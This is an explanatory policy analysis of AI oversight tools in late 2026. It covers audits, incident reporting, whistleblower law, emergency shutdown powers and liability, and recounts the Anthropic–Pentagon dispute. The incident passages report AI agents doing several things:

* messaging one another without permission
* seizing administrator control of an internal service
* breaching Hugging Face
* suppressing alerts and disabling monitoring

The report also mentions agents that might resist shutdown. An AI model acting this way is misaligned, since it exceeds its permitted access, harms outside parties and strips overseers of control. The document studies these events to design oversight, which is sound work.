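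The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had a real operational concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

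Lin had found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Both findings can be true, because a company that cannot alter a model it has delivered still decides how to train the next one. The department's worry is reasonable to that extent, but it applies to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". Her objection is strong because the majority's reading has no obvious limit.

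Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known by early December. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin ruled against the wider bans.

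### Obeying officials and obeying the law

Anthropic disobeyed a cabinet secretary but not the law, because no statute obliged it to sell Claude on the department's terms. The department was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have responded to a legal command. It would have had to comply or persuade a court to suspend the order.

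Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and Anthropic publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But a supplier that declines a contract leaves those decisions with the department, which can still use another company's model for anything the law allows.

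The dispute is only modest evidence that Anthropic treats law as binding. The company risked a large contract to keep two of its own rules, in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause development. A company can hold firmly to its own principles without being as strict about obeying statutes. Anthropic's response to the designation is more informative, because it contested the measures in court and, when it lost, used the ordinary procedure for asking judges to reconsider. Obeying in the meantime meant losing business but required little action, because the exclusion mainly binds the department and its contractors.

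xAI's turbines in Mississippi are the reverse case. State and federal officials backed the company, but a judge rejected its main defence, so their approval did not settle what the law required.

The White House's opposition to state AI laws does not suspend them. A developer that stopped reporting to California because the White House opposed SB 53 would be breaking the law, even if it had kept every promise in the Accord. A company can also cooperate with officials while suing them. Amodei signed the Accord with Trump four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, and two weeks later the company asked the court to reconsider.

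## Audits, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers

Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. State legislatures have begun to turn such promises into legal duties. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and in September, California adopted two laws on who may carry out such audits. On 18 November, California's government proposed much more, including state-set safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models. Few of these measures are in force yet.

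### Illinois's annual audit

SB 53 makes a company follow its own safety framework, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it does. Illinois addressed this in SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, copies much of SB 53 and adds a yearly audit of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. An audit has four stages:

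1. The company chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority.
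4. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

A company can defeat the audit most easily by redacting the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that affects its cybersecurity, which could include the failure that the state most needs to know about. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature. In Illinois the attorney general could probably subpoena the full text during an investigation, but the redactions might hide the problem that would justify opening one.

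The audit is also narrow, covering only the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor compares the company with its own framework, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. The audit would still have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outsider would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards and record OpenAI's reasons for omitting them.

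Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there are none for the safety of frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to develop the expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law, perhaps because they value the audits or because they expect them to find little.

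### California's rules for auditors

California started by regulating the auditors, because a bad audit can be worse than none if the public believes it. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, for example over conflicts of interest. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law.

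A developer can avoid both laws by not hiring an auditor. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no company has to use a verification organisation. It offers only a mild incentive to use one. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit that met the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The legislature also weakened the rules on auditor independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

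The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that without clear standards the register would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The objection has some merit, but standards are unlikely to appear while nobody has a reason to write them. SB 813 is meant to solve the problem by bringing safety experts and engineers from competing companies into working groups.

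### Who pays the auditor, what it sees and whom it tells

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | SB 813 gives no right of access | The developer |
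| California's November proposals | The developer pays; the state might assign the auditor | Enough of the model to test it throughout development | State regulators, without redactions |
| Evaluators embedded by Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer chooses | What the developer allows | Whoever the developer agrees to |

Even honest auditors depend on AI companies for access. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part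 in the attack. Such a model might overlook the same things as other models in its family. But METR could hardly have read tens of thousands of agent messages without using some model, and few nonprofits can afford that much computing for every investigation.

Changing who selects the auditor can make audits much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

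California's November report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors in a similar way. The Gujarat result may not fully apply to AI, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, while specialists still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit of how OpenAI handled its agents would have come months after the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company continuously, might have heard about the 27 June alert the same day and asked why the test was still running. Dario Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026 and said Anthropic would accept them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that Newsom then asked his agencies how state law could require embedded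 evaluators.

For now the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can limit or end it. It could give evaluators full access to a model it is about to release but none to an internal prototype like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It could also bar them from examining certain questions, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood not to assess its safeguards.

Evaluators who work closely with a company can also become reluctant to challenge it. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they watched. Rotating evaluators would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

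### Reporting a loss of control before anyone is hurt

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident than California's 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident had happened, and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to WXXI News and Mondaq, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and developers had to begin registering in November 2026.

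Registration gives a state a list of the companies its law covers, which is hard to compile from outside because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Illinois will require a similar filing from 2027, listing a company's main owners and three contacts for officials. Large developers will share the cost of administering the Illinois law. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue as reported by Reuters.

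Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it defines the start of that period better than California does. The period begins when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it finishes investigating.

But a short deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as an incident. Illinois copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, and Delaney and colleagues describe the texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act as substantially identical. If Cal OES was right that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, the newer laws probably would not cover it either.

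OpenAI's proposal of August 2026 deals with part of this gap. According to Chen, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal controls. Its published wording on outside systems would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but would require developers only to watch for such conduct, not to report it to the state. OpenAI was already introducing closer monitoring after the breach, so the amendment might have been easier for it to meet than for competitors that had not, though that is no reason to reject the amendment.

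Newsom's September order asked for a reporting rule that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the November report recommends a 48-hour deadline. In plain words, such a rule could read:

*Tell the state within 48 hours of having good reason to believe that your model used a computer system, account or data without permission, or evaded your monitoring, whether or not it hurt anyone.*

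Applied to OpenAI's chronology, this rule would have produced three reports:

- 27 June: responders found agents using an internal service as a message board. The report would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.
- 5 July: responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the same service. The report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
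- 20 July: investigators connected the agents with Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 22 July, 13 days earlier than SB 53's deadline would have required even if the breach had counted.

The early reports could have prevented the attack only if a state official had read them within days, understood them and asked OpenAI to stop. A rule this broad would also require reports of many trivial incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong folder. Legislators could limit the 48-hour duty to incidents involving outside systems and to serious monitoring failures, and have companies list near misses in the quarterly summaries they already send to Cal OES. Officials could then see a series of small events that a company's teams had handled separately.

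Aviation has a useful precedent for protecting people who report safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reports within ten days. AI developers have no such protection. California's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own count of more than 80 incidents, and other developers have probably noticed that their records could be used against them too. Immunity for prompt reports would make companies more candid, but it would also deprive prosecutors of evidence. One compromise would be to waive only the penalty for the reported event and leave victims free to sue.

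A company could avoid even a well-drafted reporting duty by not looking for problems it would have to report. A reporting rule therefore needs a monitoring rule too, such as the one OpenAI suggested.

### Employees who report dangers

In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages without permission, and no regulator is known to have heard of it at the time. Whistleblower protection costs a state very little and does not depend on the company deciding that an incident qualifies.

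California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order and lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act also exempts these reports from public-records requests.

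Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter. This could help when a warning never reaches senior managers, as happened at OpenAI, though quarterly reporting is slow.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had wanted to tell California about the agents' messages in May. SB 53 would have protected the engineer only if the job involved safety incidents and the engineer had reasonable cause to see a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which a few unauthorised messages hardly suggested. SB 53 also does not protect reports made to Cal OES, the office that handles incident reports. California's general whistleblower law would fill some of these gaps, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, but the engineer would still have had the least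 protection when reporting something dangerous and lawful.

Illinois adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients but keeps the narrow definition of a covered employee. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's general employment law partly makes up for this by protecting employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

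Confidentiality agreements can silence people these laws don't cover. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. SB 53 restricts such contracts only when covered employees go to the listed recipients, who do not include journalists. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill all humans". SB 53 gave him no clear protection, because he had left and was addressing the public. Anthropic is not known to have taken action against him.

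A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors and reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. It would also invalidate agreements in which workers sign these rights away. Congress is not known to have passed it. California's November report recommends extending the state's protection to contractors and former employees.

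Even strong whistleblower protection has limits, because it is hard to prove that a missed promotion or a poor reference was retaliation. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a specialist who annoys one of them has few other employers to turn to.

### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September order gave his agencies until 16 November to propose changes, including versions of measures he had vetoed in SB 1047 two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts. Its main proposals would change who decides what counts as safe:

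- Standards. The state would set minimum rules for safety, security and transparency. Under SB 53 each company sets its own.
- Testing. State-licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, apply them during training as well as before release, and give regulators their unredacted findings.
- Shutdown. Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down. The state could order them to do so in an emergency.
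- Self-improvement. The state could cap the development and use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research.

None of this is law. CalMatters reported that the legislature was due to return on 7 December and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, had promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

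Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed progress on independent evaluation but did not mention shutdown orders in the remarks CalMatters reported. Before joining the company, he helped Ziosi and colleagues write *Trust but Verify*, which also called for a response to AI that automates its own development.

The limit on self-improvement is the least developed of the proposals. A supporter quoted by Newsroom America called it a ban, while the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a power to impose a cap. The definition is also easy to evade, because a company could have an employee approve each stage of the work without really examining it. Disclosure of computing power is harder to evade and would give the state an early sign that a company was automating its research.

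### How a shutdown order would work

Under a California proposal, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises a report by Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate.

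Shutting down a model on a company's own servers mostly means ending the running programs and cancelling their passwords. A shutdown order cannot recall a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download. The order may also fail if the model interferes. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a convincing shutdown demonstration would have to include an agent that tries to prevent the shutdown.

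A shutdown power would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack by itself, because officials cannot use it against a danger they don't know about. The attack ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and California officials knew no more than OpenAI did. If officials had received a report of the events of 5 July, they could have considered stopping OpenAI's hacking tests before the tests resumed, though OpenAI could fairly have argued that control of one internal service was not a serious enough loss of control.

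Objections to the recommendations fall under four heads.

- Cost. On the revenue that Reuters reported, halting all of Anthropic's services for one day would cost the company about $178 million, and its customers would lose more. An order against a single test or training run would cost far less, so much depends on how carefully officials apply the "least restrictive" rule. The report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's public computing project, which would make audits dearer.
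- Expertise. Officials would have to judge an unfamiliar system within hours, and the people best able to advise them often work for the developers. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission. A permanent body could build up knowledge, but it would compete with the companies for staff.
- Constitutionality. Developers could argue that a halt without a prior hearing denies them due process. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining with a hearing afterwards. A company could also claim that a shutdown censors speech, which is a less settled question. California's orders would affect users in other states, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the court refused to strike down a Californian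 law merely because it had effects elsewhere. Congress could still override the whole scheme by pre-emption.
- Competition. A cap on self-improving AI would bind developers within California's reach and leave Chinese ones free. Small companies would suffer most if the standards applied to everyone. The governor's summary says "all AI companies", but UA.News describes standards for major developers, so the bill's definition will matter a good deal.

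The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues more broadly for keeping the SB 53 approach, because mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument was strong in 2025, but the breaches have weakened it, because the companies' published frameworks did not prevent them and the reporting duty did not capture them. Detailed technical rules could still go out of date quickly, which is a reason to let the state revise its standards without a new statute each time.

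### Fines, liability and insurance

The maximum penalties in the three state laws are fixed sums, and even Illinois's $3 million for a repeated violation equals only about 24 minutes of Anthropic's reported revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, like the EU's 3 per cent, grows with the company. Regulators can also impose it for a breach that did no measurable harm, such as concealing a near miss, but they must still detect the breach and prove it.

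Florida's product liability claims against OpenAI rest partly on strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Courts already apply this standard to activities such as blasting. Under it, Hugging Face would not have had to argue over whether the attack was foreseeable. Strict liability also lets victims sue without waiting for a regulator, and it gives companies a reason to take precautions that no rule yet lists.

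Its main weakness appears in the worst disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *D* the damage and *A* the most the company could pay. Its expected bill is

*q* × the smaller of *D* and *A*.

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of $200 billion in damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million. A company that considered only its own losses would spend at most $50 million a year to remove the risk. Strict liability also does little about near misses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposed punitive damages, which are awards above the actual loss, when a small accident reveals a much larger danger.

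Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available for victims. The insurer would also inspect the company and, unlike an auditor, would have its own money at risk. If the company in the example had to buy $10 billion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $10 million a year, and the insurer could charge less if the company isolated its tests properly. However, the cover would not make up the $150 billion shortfall, because the company could have paid the first $10 billion itself.

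Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price, and there have been few losses involving AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Governments that require AI companies to carry insurance may have to limit their liability in return, as the United States does for nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law limits the industry's total liability to roughly $16 billion.

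None of the three state laws on frontier AI imposes strict liability or requires insurance. Fines linked to revenue suit duties such as reporting and auditing, which a developer can breach without injuring anyone. Liability is appropriate when there is actual damage, and insurance would be most useful for developers too small to pay for the harm they could cause.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Gap it would close | Legal status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
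|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Nobody checks whether a company follows its framework | Law in Illinois, from 2028 | The company picks the auditor and redacts the report |
| Recognised verifiers and auditor register | Unqualified or dependent auditors | Law in California, due by 2028 and 2029 | No developer has to use them |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders arrive months after an incident | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI | The company controls access |
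| Registration | States do not know which companies their laws cover | Begun in New York; required in Illinois from 2027 | Reveals nothing about safety |
| Reporting of loss of control and near misses | Present laws mostly require death, injury or enormous damage | Proposed in California | Companies can avoid finding incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Only insiders see the early signs | Law in California and Illinois; federal bill not passed | Covers few employees and few kinds of danger |
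| State standards and testing during training | Companies set their own rules | Proposed in California | Few qualified testers and no agreed measures |
| Emergency shutdown | The state has no quick way to stop a dangerous model | Proposed in California | Useless without early information |
| Cap on self-improving AI | No limit on automated AI development | Proposed in California | Nominal human approval could evade it |
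| Fines scaled to revenue | Fixed penalties are trivial for large companies | Law in the EU; absent from the three state laws | Officials must detect and prove a breach |
| Strict liability | Victims must prove carelessness | Claimed in Florida's suit; absent from the three state laws | Companies cannot pay for the largest disasters |
| Compulsory insurance | A developer may be unable to compensate victims | Absent from the three state laws | Insurers have little data for setting prices |
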